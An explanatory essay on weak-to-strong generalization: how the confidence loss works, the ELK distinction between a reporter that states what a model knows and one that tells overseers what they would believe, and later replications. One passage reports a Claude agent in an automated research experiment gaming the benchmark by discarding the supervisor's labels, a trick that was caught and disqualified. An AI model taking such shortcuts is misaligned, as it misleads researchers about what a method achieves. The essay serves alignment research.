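# What a strong AI model falls back on when it rejects weak labels

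## Weak labels, strong students and two ways of answering

In weak-to-strong training, an AI model (the strong student) learns from labels produced by a less capable model (the weak supervisor). Some of these labels are wrong, yet the student often ends up more accurate than the labels. Some of its answers must therefore come from somewhere other than the supervisor.

Suppose a small model labels a long list of statements true or false, and it labels "a cat is a mammal" false. A much larger model then trains on all these labels, but when researchers later ask it whether a cat is a mammal, it answers "true". This is called an override, because the student (the larger model) contradicts the weak label. The student may have answered from a stored fact about cats. But it also learned language from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may have given the answer that people usually give. Both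 sources lead to the same answer here because people are right about cats.

The two ways of answering give different answers to questions that people get wrong. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested the language models of the day on 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Asked whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, OpenAI's GPT-3 falsely answered that it can help. If a weak supervisor correctly marked this claim false and the student answered "true", that would also be an override, but its source would much more likely be common opinion than medical knowledge.

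### Training on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI devised the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for a problem that was hard to study directly. Developers steer AI models largely by having people judge the models' outputs, and this works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. They probably can't if a model writes a million lines of intricate code. In the experiments, a small model represents the human judge, and a large model represents a future system more capable than the people judging it. The essay *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes the long-run aim, which is for a model to learn the concept of truth from questions that people can answer, even imperfectly, and apply it to questions that they can't.

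In the first of three steps, researchers make the weak supervisor by training a small language model on correct labels for some task. The supervisor then labels a new batch of examples, and its predictions, both right and wrong, are the weak labels.

The student is a much larger base model, meaning a language model that has so far learned only to predict text. Next, they train it on the fresh batch with the weak labels, and never on the correct ones.

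In the last step, researchers train another copy of the large model on correct labels for comparison and measure how well it does. Burns and colleagues treat this result, called the ceiling, as a rough measure of everything the large model knows about the task.

The three accuracies combine into one score, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

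Suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions the supervisor gets 700 right, the ceiling model 900 and the student 850. The ceiling model gets 200 more right than the supervisor and the student gets 150 more, so the PGR is 150/200, or 0.75. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would also get 700 right, for a PGR of 0, while one that matched the ceiling model would have a PGR of 1.

Burns and colleagues ran the procedure with models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language benchmarks, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case. On the language benchmarks, they recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover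 over 40 percent with supervisors close to their own size. On chatbot replies, they usually recovered about 10 percent. These results came from training on the weak labels alone, before the researchers added an auxiliary confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for giving high probability to its own current answer, even when that answer differs from the label.

It is odd that plain training works at all, since it only pushes the student towards the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that fits the labels should end up imitating the supervisor perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero. Real students train briefly on limited data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts the theoretical explanations offered since. Some assume that the student can represent more than its teacher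 can. Others assume that the training constrains the student more heavily or differently, or that it stops before the student has absorbed all the teacher's errors. These explanations address how a student avoids copying a bad label, and they are compatible with more than one view of what it answers instead.

PGR doesn't show what the student's correct answers rest on either. In the example above, the student must have correctly answered at least 150 questions that the supervisor got wrong, and the score is 0.75 whatever those answers rest on. A good score can even come from a method that ignores the supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better weak-to-strong methods. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and reached a PGR of 0.23 with a pair of small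 open models. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days. On a set of mathematics problems, however, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it dropped the supervisor and had the student pick the most common answer every time. Anthropic detected the trick and disqualified the entry.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied one of the best legitimate methods to a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and gained half a percentage point, which is within the noise. The method corrects weak labels using the large model's own preference between two replies, so it helps only where the model has a usable preference. On the new data, those preferences were too slight to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences too crudely, by forcing a one-word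 choice.

### The SmartVault

A common reading of such results, discussed in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), is that weak labels mostly draw out the student's latent knowledge rather than teach it anything new. Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out internally, whether or not it appears in its outputs. The phrase comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) wrote for the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, two years before the weak-to-strong experiments. They built the report around a story.

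The SmartVault is a building that guards a diamond with a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. Its owner can watch the room on camera but doesn't know how to work the devices, so an AI works them. The AI's core is a predictor that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and produces the footage the camera would show if the AI carried those actions out. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for actions whose footage they would approve of.

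Some actions would earn the owner's approval undeservedly. They might leave a fake on the pedestal, or make the camera show a safe diamond whatever is happening in the room. The owner sees only the footage and can't tell. But the predictor got the footage right, and it could hardly have done so unless its internal calculations took the tampering into account. Otherwise it couldn't have worked out what the camera would show once the camera stopped showing the room.

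So the owner would like to ask the predictor what is going on. Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output on the same network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The obvious way to train a reporter is on simple scenes, where people can follow everything and feel confident of the answers. The hope is that it will still answer truthfully about scenes that people can't follow.

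This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator answers by reporting what the model has computed. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the points that the diamond occupies and puts the result into terms people use, such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from only the predicted footage and the actions. In the report's terms, this is the difference between giving the human the answer they should believe and the answer they would believe.

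The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of solutions from outsiders, illustrates the difference with two worlds. In the first, the diamond is safe. In the second, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera, so the footage is identical. When the owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both worlds because it works from the footage. The direct translator answers yes in the first world and no in the second.

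Researchers still use the distinction, including for ordinary language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes models whose internal features track the truth while their outputs follow what an evaluator can observe. In one test, a small chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Although the model could probably do the addition, its accuracy before any further training was only 52.6 percent, because it leaned so strongly towards agreeing with the user.

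### What the labels reward

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how far its answers depart from the labels. Suppose that people have labelled the simple scenes without error. Then, for every scene in the training set, what happened is the same as what a person would conclude. The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers and have identical loss, so the labels are no reason to prefer either. Which one training produces depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data just as well. Christiano and colleagues did not think it obvious which reporter that bias would favour, and this uncertainty was enough to make them distrust the method.

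One labelling mistake breaks the tie in favour of the human simulator. Suppose the labeller misjudges one scene in 10,000, in a way that a good model of the labeller would predict. The human simulator reproduces the wrong label, while the direct translator gives the true answer, which training counts as an error. Under the usual loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the label), a reporter that puts 99 percent on each of its answers has a loss of about 0.01 when it agrees with the label and about 4.6 when it contradicts it. Over the whole set, the direct translator's average loss is therefore about 0.0005 higher. The difference is tiny, but it always counts against the direct translator, and collecting more labels with the same kind of mistake won't remove it.

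The human simulator has an advantage only when the labeller's errors are systematic, because neither reporter can predict random slips, which raise the loss of both. Even a slightly lower loss need not determine which reporter training produces. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues argue that a training method biased towards the honest reporter could tolerate a few errors. If 10,000 examples were enough to teach it direct translation, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do no harm. They also suggest penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, and rechecking the few examples that most influence the reporter.

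Weak-to-strong training is nowhere near such error rates. The supervisor in the numerical example gets three questions in ten wrong, but Burns and colleagues note that a weak model's errors depend on the example, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise. If only the loss mattered, the student should learn to simulate its supervisor. Since students often override their supervisors instead, inductive bias or the short training must have a large effect.

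The essay *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that an AI whose task already involves predicting people can reuse that machinery to predict their answers, but may need new machinery to translate its own conclusions into words. Christiano and colleagues consider such reuse almost inevitable when the predictor and reporter are trained together. The point applies especially to language models, because their pretraining consists of predicting text, most of it written by people.

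### Imitating a supervisor and imitating people

In the SmartVault story, the human simulator models the same person who labels the scenes. In weak-to-strong training, the labeler and the people the student simulates can differ. The supervisor is a small model with its own weaknesses, while the people the student can predict best are the writers of its pretraining text. The student could therefore imitate either its supervisor or those writers.

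Supervisor imitation means predicting the labels a particular supervisor would give, including the wrong ones. A student that predicts the typical human answer, which is the one people give most often in its pretraining text, is imitating people in general.

The two kinds of imitation bring different errors. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the product 1241 × 123, it returned 14812, about a tenth of the correct figure. Nobody believes that answer; the model gave it because it had failed to learn multiplication from its training text. A weak supervisor's labels may be full of errors of this sort. Lin and colleagues contrast them with "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are likely given the training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model made a harmless remark about glass, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad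 luck. The larger model repeated the superstition because it was better at predicting human writing. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, conclude more generally that a model may output common misconceptions because it learned to imitate human text, so what it outputs can differ from what it knows.

The 2023 experiments bear mainly on supervisor imitation. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more than enough capacity to copy those mistakes. Burns and colleagues caution that the students may not have had a ready feature for "what this supervisor would label", because nobody had pretrained them to predict small, weak models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may imitate human supervisors much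 more easily. Another reason for caution is that many of the tasks probably appear in the pretraining text, at least indirectly. A student could have learned the correct answers there as facts, or as the things people write when such a question comes up.

The sources agree on some of the statements used so far and differ on others. The supervisor's labels here are invented, and the last column assumes that most text repeats the misconception.

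| Statement | Correct answer | Supervisor's label | Typical human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is a mammal | True | False | True |
| Coughing can stop a heart attack | False | False | True |
| Smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck | False | True | True |

A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would override none of these labels. A student that answered from knowledge would override the labels on the cat and the mirror. A student that gave the typical human answer would override the labels on the cat and the coughing. It too would have stopped imitating its supervisor, but it would still be imitating people. If a benchmark consists mostly of statements like the one about cats, the last two students will both get a high PGR on it.

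Three answers are on offer to the question of what takes the label's place:

- The student falls back on its own knowledge, and acts as a direct translator of what it has worked out to be true.
- The student falls back on the typical human answer, which it learned to predict in pretraining.
- The student falls back on whichever feature has the greatest salience, that is, whichever is most prominent and easiest to pick up in its internal representations, whether that feature is truth, common opinion or something else.

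## How the confidence loss lets a student override a label

Plain training never rewards a student for overriding a label. Suppose the supervisor gives "a cat is a mammal" a 20 percent chance of being true, while the student gives it 60 percent. Training on this example lowers the student's estimate towards 20 percent.

Burns and colleagues added the auxiliary confidence loss because they wanted the student to learn what its supervisor was trying to label without learning its mistakes. With their weakest supervisor and largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

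### The formula

The student's loss on a statement is a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(p, w) + α · CE(p, h)

- p is the probability that the student currently gives to "true".
- w is the weak label, meaning the probability that the supervisor gives to "true".
- h is the student's hardened answer, which is 1 if p is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise.
- α (alpha) is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the student's own answer counts against the label.
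- CE is cross-entropy, which measures how badly p fits a target q: CE(p, q) = −q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p). It is lowest when p equals q.

The first term trains the student on the weak labels as usual. The second treats the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no, as another label.

The two terms share the same p, and cross-entropy changes in a straight line as the target changes. They therefore merge into a single cross-entropy against a mixed target:

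loss = CE(p, (1 − α) · w + α · h)

In this form, the student still trains on one label per statement, but that label combines the supervisor's label with the student's own answer. The training program recomputes h at every step, so the combined label can change abruptly when the student's answer changes.

### A worked example

Suppose the statement about cats has a weak label of 0.2, the threshold is 0.5 and α is 0.75. If the student predicts 0.6, its answer hardens to 1 and the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80. If it predicts 0.4, its answer hardens to 0 and the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.05.

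Plain training would move both students towards 0.20. The confidence loss moves the first one up and the second one down, although they started only 0.2 apart. It matters only which side of the threshold the student is on, not how sure it is. A student at 0.95 also gets a target of 0.80, so it becomes slightly less confident but still answers "true".

The outcome depends on α. These are the targets for the same weak label of 0.2:

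| α | Target if the student leans towards "true" | Target if the student leans towards "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

With α at 0.25, a student that leans towards "true" gets a target of 0.40. As its prediction moves towards that target, it crosses the threshold, its hardened answer flips to 0, and the target drops to 0.15, so the student ends up agreeing with the label. With α at 0.5 or 0.75, the target stays on the student's side of the threshold, and the student can keep its answer. For this label, that requires an α above 0.375.

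When α is above 0.5, the target always falls on the same side of 0.5 as the student's hardened answer, whatever the label. If the hardened answer is 1, the target is at least α, even if the supervisor's label is 0 (certainly false), and if the hardened answer is 0, the target is at most 1 − α. When α is exactly 0.5, a label of 0 against a hardened answer of 1, or the reverse, gives a target of 0.5, which trains the student to give both answers equal probability.

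The loss can therefore protect and strengthen an override but can't start one, because the student must already be on the opposite side of the threshold from the label. The student can still change sides later, since training on other statements alters the same network and may move p across the threshold.

### What decides the side the student starts on

Three details of the implementation determine what the student's "own answer" is by the time the loss begins to protect it.

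One is the output layer, which in a base model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) as a possible continuation of the text. Burns and colleagues replaced it with a layer that has two outputs, which start with the base model's weights for the tokens "0" and "1". Before training on the weak labels, the student's answer is therefore the base model's preference for writing "1" rather than "0" after the statement. That preference comes entirely from pretraining and may have little to do with whether the statement is true. When the researchers prompted models without training them, they added instructions such as to respond with 1 if the answer is correct. A student without such an instruction has to learn what its two outputs mean from the weak labels.

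The label has time to change a student's answer because α starts at zero and rises steadily over the first 20 percent of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. In the example about cats, the label can do this until α passes 0.375, which happens after 10 percent of training for the largest students and 15 percent for the rest. The student therefore later falls back on the answer of a model that has already absorbed some of the labels, including some of the wrong ones, rather than on the base model's original answer. It hasn't absorbed all of them, because training makes two passes through the data, so the first 20 percent covers only 40 percent of the examples. The student first sees the rest when α is already at its maximum.

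The warm-up is a weakness if the labels are very easy to copy. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding a sentence to every prompt that revealed the supervisor's answer. The average PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, and from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training. The student can probably learn to repeat the label before α has risen far, and from then on its own answer and the label agree. The loss still helped on several tasks.

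The third detail is the threshold t, which Burns and colleagues set separately for each batch (the group of examples that the student processes in one training step) instead of fixing it at 0.5. They choose t so that exactly half of the examples fall above it, which means the hardened answer depends on how a statement ranks against the others in its batch. In a batch of 32, the 16 statements to which the student gives the highest probabilities count as true and the other 16 count as false. If the student gives 20 of the statements probabilities above 0.6, a statement at 0.6 counts as false. With a weak label of 0.2, its target is then 0.05, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.5 would make it 0.80.

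Without such a rule, the student could satisfy the second term perfectly by calling every statement true with complete certainty. Forcing an even split prevents this, but it also builds in the assumption that half of the statements are true. That assumption was correct in the original experiments because the researchers had balanced their datasets. For other data, they recommend estimating the proportion from the weak labels. The rule made little difference for most pairs of models and most datasets, but it improved results significantly in a few cases. The researchers also report that confidence losses work poorly on very unbalanced data, a problem shared by methods that use no labels.

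### Nothing in the loss refers to truth

The formula contains the student's current answer, the supervisor's label, a weight and a threshold, but not the correct answer. Burns and colleagues describe the aim as steering the student towards what it already knows internally, but the only information the loss uses about the student is its current answer.

Suppose the supervisor rightly gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack, but the student gives it 0.6 because its pretraining text often repeats the claim. With the settings of the worked example, the target is 0.80, the same as for the cat. The loss strengthens this false override as much as the true one. It raises accuracy only where the student's own answers are right more often than the labels they replace, regardless of what those answers are based on.

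### Where the loss comes from

Training a model on its own confident answers is a much older idea than weak-to-strong training. It comes from semi-supervised learning, where a few examples have correct labels and the rest have none. Burns and colleagues relate their loss to entropy minimization, which they trace to a 2004 paper by Grandvalet and Bengio. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is highest at a probability of 0.5 and zero at complete certainty. Adding the entropy of the model's predictions to the loss pushes the model to make confident predictions on unlabelled examples.

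Penalising uncertainty helps if examples of the same class form clusters with sparse gaps between them. The model is unsure about examples close to its dividing line, and a line through a cluster has more examples close to it than a line through a gap. The penalty therefore moves the line into a gap. The penalty works for any property that separates the examples cleanly, even if it isn't the one the researchers had in mind.

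The confidence loss is closely related to self-training, in which a model labels the unlabelled examples itself, then trains on those labels as if they were correct. The second term of the loss does this at every step. The mixed target resembles "bootstrapping" for noisy labels, a method Reed and colleagues proposed in 2014, in which the model trains on a blend of the given label and its own prediction. The main change in 2023 was to apply these ideas to a student that is far more capable than whatever produced the labels and has to resist errors that follow a pattern instead of being random.

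A short derivation by the research group EleutherAI shows how close the loss is to entropy minimization. If the student's answer stays a probability instead of being rounded to 0 or 1, the second term becomes CE(p, p), which is the entropy of p. But rounding makes a large difference near the threshold. At p = 0.6, an example pushes on the student's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), with a strength of 0.4 in the rounded version and about 0.1 in the entropy version. At p = 0.51, the figures are 0.49 and 0.01. Rounding therefore pushes the student strongly toward answers to which it assigns only a slightly higher probability, while an entropy penalty acts mostly on answers to which it already assigns a clearly higher one.

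Burns and colleagues tried an entropy penalty and a similar penalty based on the squared distance from 0.5. Both helped in early experiments that trained only a final layer on top of a frozen model, but they generally did worse than the rounded version when the whole model was trainable. Another variant multiplies the probabilities of supervisor and student and rescales them to sum to one. For a weak label of 0.2, a student at 0.6 gets a target of 0.27, which still favors the supervisor's answer, while a student at 0.9 gets 0.69, which favors its own. The student therefore has to be more confident than the supervisor to override the label. This variant beat plain training but performed poorly compared with the main loss on the two tasks where they tested both, even though its rule seems more sensible.

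### How well the gain has held up

Later experiments have found smaller and less consistent gains than the original ones. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so this is only weak evidence of a benefit on a typical dataset. The result fits the original one, since the loss also has little effect at the point on the original charts where EleutherAI estimated its two models would fall. EleutherAI also tried other changes to the loss, including one that skips every example on which the student is already confident, but none was convincingly better than plain training.

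A wider gap between supervisor and student produced larger effects in both directions. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-14B on labels from either the old, very small GPT-2 or the more capable Qwen-1.8B. They used three of the original benchmarks: SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (common-sense questions about a story). The figures are PGR in percent, and the last column is their own method.

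| Supervisor | Benchmark | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46 | 61 | 65 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 4 | −11 | 15 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21 | 27 | 35 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 45 | 59 | 71 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 18 | 33 | 41 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21 | 21 | 45 |

On BoolQ, with GPT-2 as supervisor, the student trained with the confidence loss reached 62 percent accuracy, below GPT-2's own 65 percent. It reached 90 percent when trained on correct labels. The student had probably learned so little about the task from GPT-2's labels that its own answers were still poor when α rose, and the loss then reinforced them. With the better supervisor, the confidence loss nearly doubled the PGR on BoolQ.

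Lang and colleagues deal with this by training the student to predict whether its own answer to a question will be right. They use that answer as the label only when the predicted chance is above 80 percent. The predicted chance was 99.6 percent for a question whose answer is "cancer", but 13.4 percent for one about whether "acid snow" forms when certain gases dissolve in rain. Without this filter, PGR on CosmosQA with the better supervisor fell from 45 percent to 21 percent. Unlike the original loss, the filter requires correct answers to some other set of questions, in this case science exam questions.

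Two related studies compared the loss with reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the prediction and the label in the formula. If the weak label is 0.2, reverse cross-entropy pushes the student's prediction all the way towards 0, wherever it starts. This also makes students confident, but in the answer the supervisor prefers. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models to pick the more harmless of two replies. Adding the confidence term to ordinary training improved results modestly, and adding it to reverse cross-entropy worked better still.

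The second study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, compared the losses on 12 combinations of dataset and model pair, with students of up to 14 billion parameters. The confidence loss beat plain training in all six comparisons on judging helpfulness but in only one of six on judging harmlessness, where plain training already scored above 93 percent. Its largest gain was 1.7 percentage points. These are its best results from several settings of the weight and the warm-up, which Xu and colleagues found needed careful tuning. Losses that combine ordinary and reverse cross-entropy did better in every comparison.

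Their test also changed two of the details described above. The output layer started from random weights, so the student had no answer of its own until it had trained on the labels. The published formula puts the rising weight on the weak label instead of the student's answer, which would reverse the warm-up, though this may be only a notation error.

Xu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect confidence to help. They derive an upper bound on the student's expected error that includes the entropy of the student's predictions, so greater confidence lowers this bound if the other terms stay the same. But another term depends on how far the student's answers are from the truth, and confidence in wrong answers can increase it.

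The loss has also had mixed results outside yes-or-no questions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) mostly studied supervisors trained on one kind of data and labeling another, such as wildlife photos from unfamiliar cameras. Across their image and text tasks, the confidence loss beat plain training in 4 of 11 comparisons. It did 1.4 points better on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, but slightly worse in all five comparisons on Amazon reviews. Most of these tasks have more than two possible answers, so a rule that counts half of each batch as true can't be applied unchanged.

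None of these tests repeats the setting in which the loss did best, where a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4. The evidence for the large original gain therefore still comes from one set of experiments.

Another approach is to remove bad labels instead of letting the student override them. Burns and colleagues had little success with a simple version that kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident about. It helped when about 60 percent of the labels were correct, but stopped helping once 70 to 80 percent were. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that learns which labels to trust. On Social IQa, a benchmark about everyday social situations, the method beat plain training for all eight pairs of models, by 0.7 to 2.5 points. With a 14-billion-parameter student, it did slightly better than training on correct labels.

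One method that Claude agents found in Wen and colleagues' experiment replaces the fixed α with a separate judgement for each example. It first measures the base model's preference between two chat replies, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong about that pair, and combines the label with the base model's preference using Bayes' rule. The less reliable the label appears, the closer the result is to what the base model preferred before any training. The method reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models but made no measurable difference on Claude Sonnet 4.

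## The view that the student falls back on what it knows

The confidence loss helps only if the student's own answers are good. Burns and colleagues expected good answers because they think a capable base model already understands the tasks people want it to do. For instance, a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether code does what the user asked for. The supervisor then only has to elicit what the student already knows.

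Suppose a supervisor marks 1,000 scientific statements true or false and gets 300 of them wrong. These labels are too poor to teach science, but they may be good enough to show a student that the task is to judge truth rather than grammar or politeness. The student can then answer from its own knowledge. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a similar explanation of the 2023 results, in which GPT-4 may have worked out each task from GPT-2's labels and already known enough to do the rest. The confidence loss keeps the 300 wrong labels from degrading the student's answers once it has grasped the task.

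In this sense, a model can know something that is false. Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty, or reporting what the model believes, from truthfulness, or reporting what is true. If their view is right, a student that overrides a label acts like the direct translator in the SmartVault story and gives its own best judgement, which may be mistaken.

Burns and colleagues treat this as an assumption that needs testing. Their plan for aligning superhuman models relies on the base model having a concept, such as honesty, that extends to new cases in the way people would endorse if they understood everything the model does. The concept must also be natural enough to the model that researchers can elicit it.

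### Prompting and finetuning

Researchers can also get answers from a base model by prompting it, which means giving it text to continue. A few-shot prompt contains several questions with their answers, followed by the one the model has to answer. Burns and colleagues argue that prompting elicits likely human text, whereas finetuning (further training, here on labels) elicits what the model knows, regardless of how it knows it.

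The difference would matter most for a model that knows more than people do. Even if such a model had worked out that a popular drug was useless, the most likely continuation of a question about the drug would still be the answer people usually write. Finetuning rewards the student for matching the labels, whether or not its output resembles human writing, and the student can use any internal information that helps it match them.

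This argument is an intuition, and it has the same gap as the training in the SmartVault story. Wherever people are right, correct labels reward a model for predicting people's answers as much as for reporting what it knows.

The experiments don't show whether the student falls back on what it knows or on its predictions of likely human text. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared finetuning with prompts that contained five labelled examples. When the labels were correct, prompting the largest models worked about as well as finetuning on many of the tasks. When the labels were weak, prompting the largest students matched or beat plain finetuning, although finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better than either. Predicting likely human text therefore often gave correct answers on these tasks, and a finetuned student could have scored well by doing the same.

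Finetuning on weak labels can even keep a model from using what it knows. In chess, students with much weaker supervisors sometimes solved fewer puzzles than the same models solved without finetuning, by continuing the list of moves.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, tried to make GPT-3.5 talk like a pirate without becoming less accurate, using pirate answers written by a weaker model, Falcon 7B. Falcon wrongly named John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. When GPT-3.5 saw some of Falcon's answers as examples in a prompt, it used the pirate style and correctly named Paul Newman. But after finetuning on Falcon's answers, it failed to find rhymes for "instruct", which the original model did easily. Somerstep and colleagues therefore recommend having the student rewrite the weak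 answers through prompting before it trains on them. They finetuned without a confidence loss, so their result is evidence against the general claim that finetuning brings out knowledge, but not against using the confidence loss.

### What happened to the supervisor's mistakes

The main evidence for the view comes from 22 language benchmarks that Burns and colleagues turned into yes-or-no questions in a 2023 study. The researchers used models that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They held out the full GPT-4 model and about half of the tasks while developing their methods, to avoid fitting the methods to the test.

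With the confidence loss, the median PGR was nearly 80 percent, so a GPT-2-level supervisor could bring GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's performance. On many tasks the student recovered almost the whole gap, even with the smallest supervisors. With smaller students, however, the loss did slightly worse than plain training. The view predicts this pattern, since a student that knows little more than its supervisor has little to fall back on. But larger models are also better at predicting what people write, so the pattern doesn't show whether the students used that ability or their own knowledge.

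Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Here are two invented students whose supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 questions right:

| | Correct labels kept | Mistakes corrected | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 680 of 700 | 100 of 300 | 78% | 88% |
| Student B | 650 of 700 | 200 of 300 | 85% | 75% |

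Student A copied most of its errors from its supervisor. Student B's answers match the truth more often than they match the labels it trained on. On yes-or-no questions, this happens exactly when a student corrects more than half of its supervisor's mistakes.

Under plain training, real students looked like student A, with agreement that was consistently high and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly on questions that the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the settings where the loss worked best, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, as it does for student B. In those settings, at least, the student was doing much more than ignoring labels at random, which would have meant rejecting correct labels too.

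The way accuracy changed during training also fits this view. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. The student seems to have learned the task early and the supervisor's errors later. Burns and colleagues measured the damage by using the correct answers to choose when to stop training, which they call cheating because nobody would have those answers in practice. For large gaps, this raised PGR by about 15 percentage points under plain training, compared with using the weak labels to choose when to stop. With the confidence loss, it raised PGR by only about 5 points, so the loss had already prevented much of the damage.

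The view can also explain why larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, since more knowledge would give them better answers of their own. But Burns and colleagues suggest another explanation, that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models when they train on limited data. Studies of distillation, in which one model trains to reproduce another's predictions, had already found such fitting surprisingly difficult.

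A further experiment shows how much the student's accuracy depends on the kind of error in its labels. Burns and colleagues took one model's internal features on science questions and trained simple classifiers on them. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use them all, so the student could reproduce every one of the supervisor's mistakes and ended up hardly better than its supervisor. When the researchers replaced these mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce, and the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy.

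A student can override random errors without knowing the answers beforehand, because such errors cancel out over thousands of examples. A high PGR is therefore evidence of prior knowledge only to the extent that the supervisor's errors follow a pattern the student could have learned. The errors of small language models probably follow patterns, since students under plain training copied many of them.

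### Reading the correct answers off the student

A more direct test uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). The probes here were linear, so they could only take a weighted sum of the activations. A classifier this simple does well only if the model already holds the information in an easily usable form.

Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on the last layer of activations before the output, and compared average accuracy on a subset of the language tasks:

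| What they trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A probe on the base model, using correct labels | 72% |
| The whole model on weak labels, then a probe using correct labels | 78% |
| The whole model on correct labels | 82% |

Although many weak labels were wrong, training on them closed 60 percent of the accuracy gap between a probe on the base model and full training on correct labels. The probe on the weakly trained student was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of a student trained on weak labels alone. The student therefore contained information about the correct answers that its outputs didn't reflect. We would expect this if weak labels mostly draw out existing knowledge but also teach some bad habits.

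But the probe needed its own correct labels, so the result shows that the information was present in the student, but not that the student falls back on this information when it overrides a label. "Correct" here also means matching the benchmark's answer key, and some keys reflect human opinion. If the student had a feature for the typical human answer, a probe could use that feature wherever the typical answer matched the key.

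### A student that had never seen a class label

GPT-4's pretraining text probably included many of the test questions, so Burns and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images, where remembered human answers couldn't help. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, which teaches a network to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture, without captions, class names or any other labels.

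AlexNet labelled pictures from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The researchers trained a linear probe on each student's features with 40,000 of these labels and tested it on 10,000 other pictures. The ceiling is the accuracy of a probe trained on correct labels.

| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (smaller) | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
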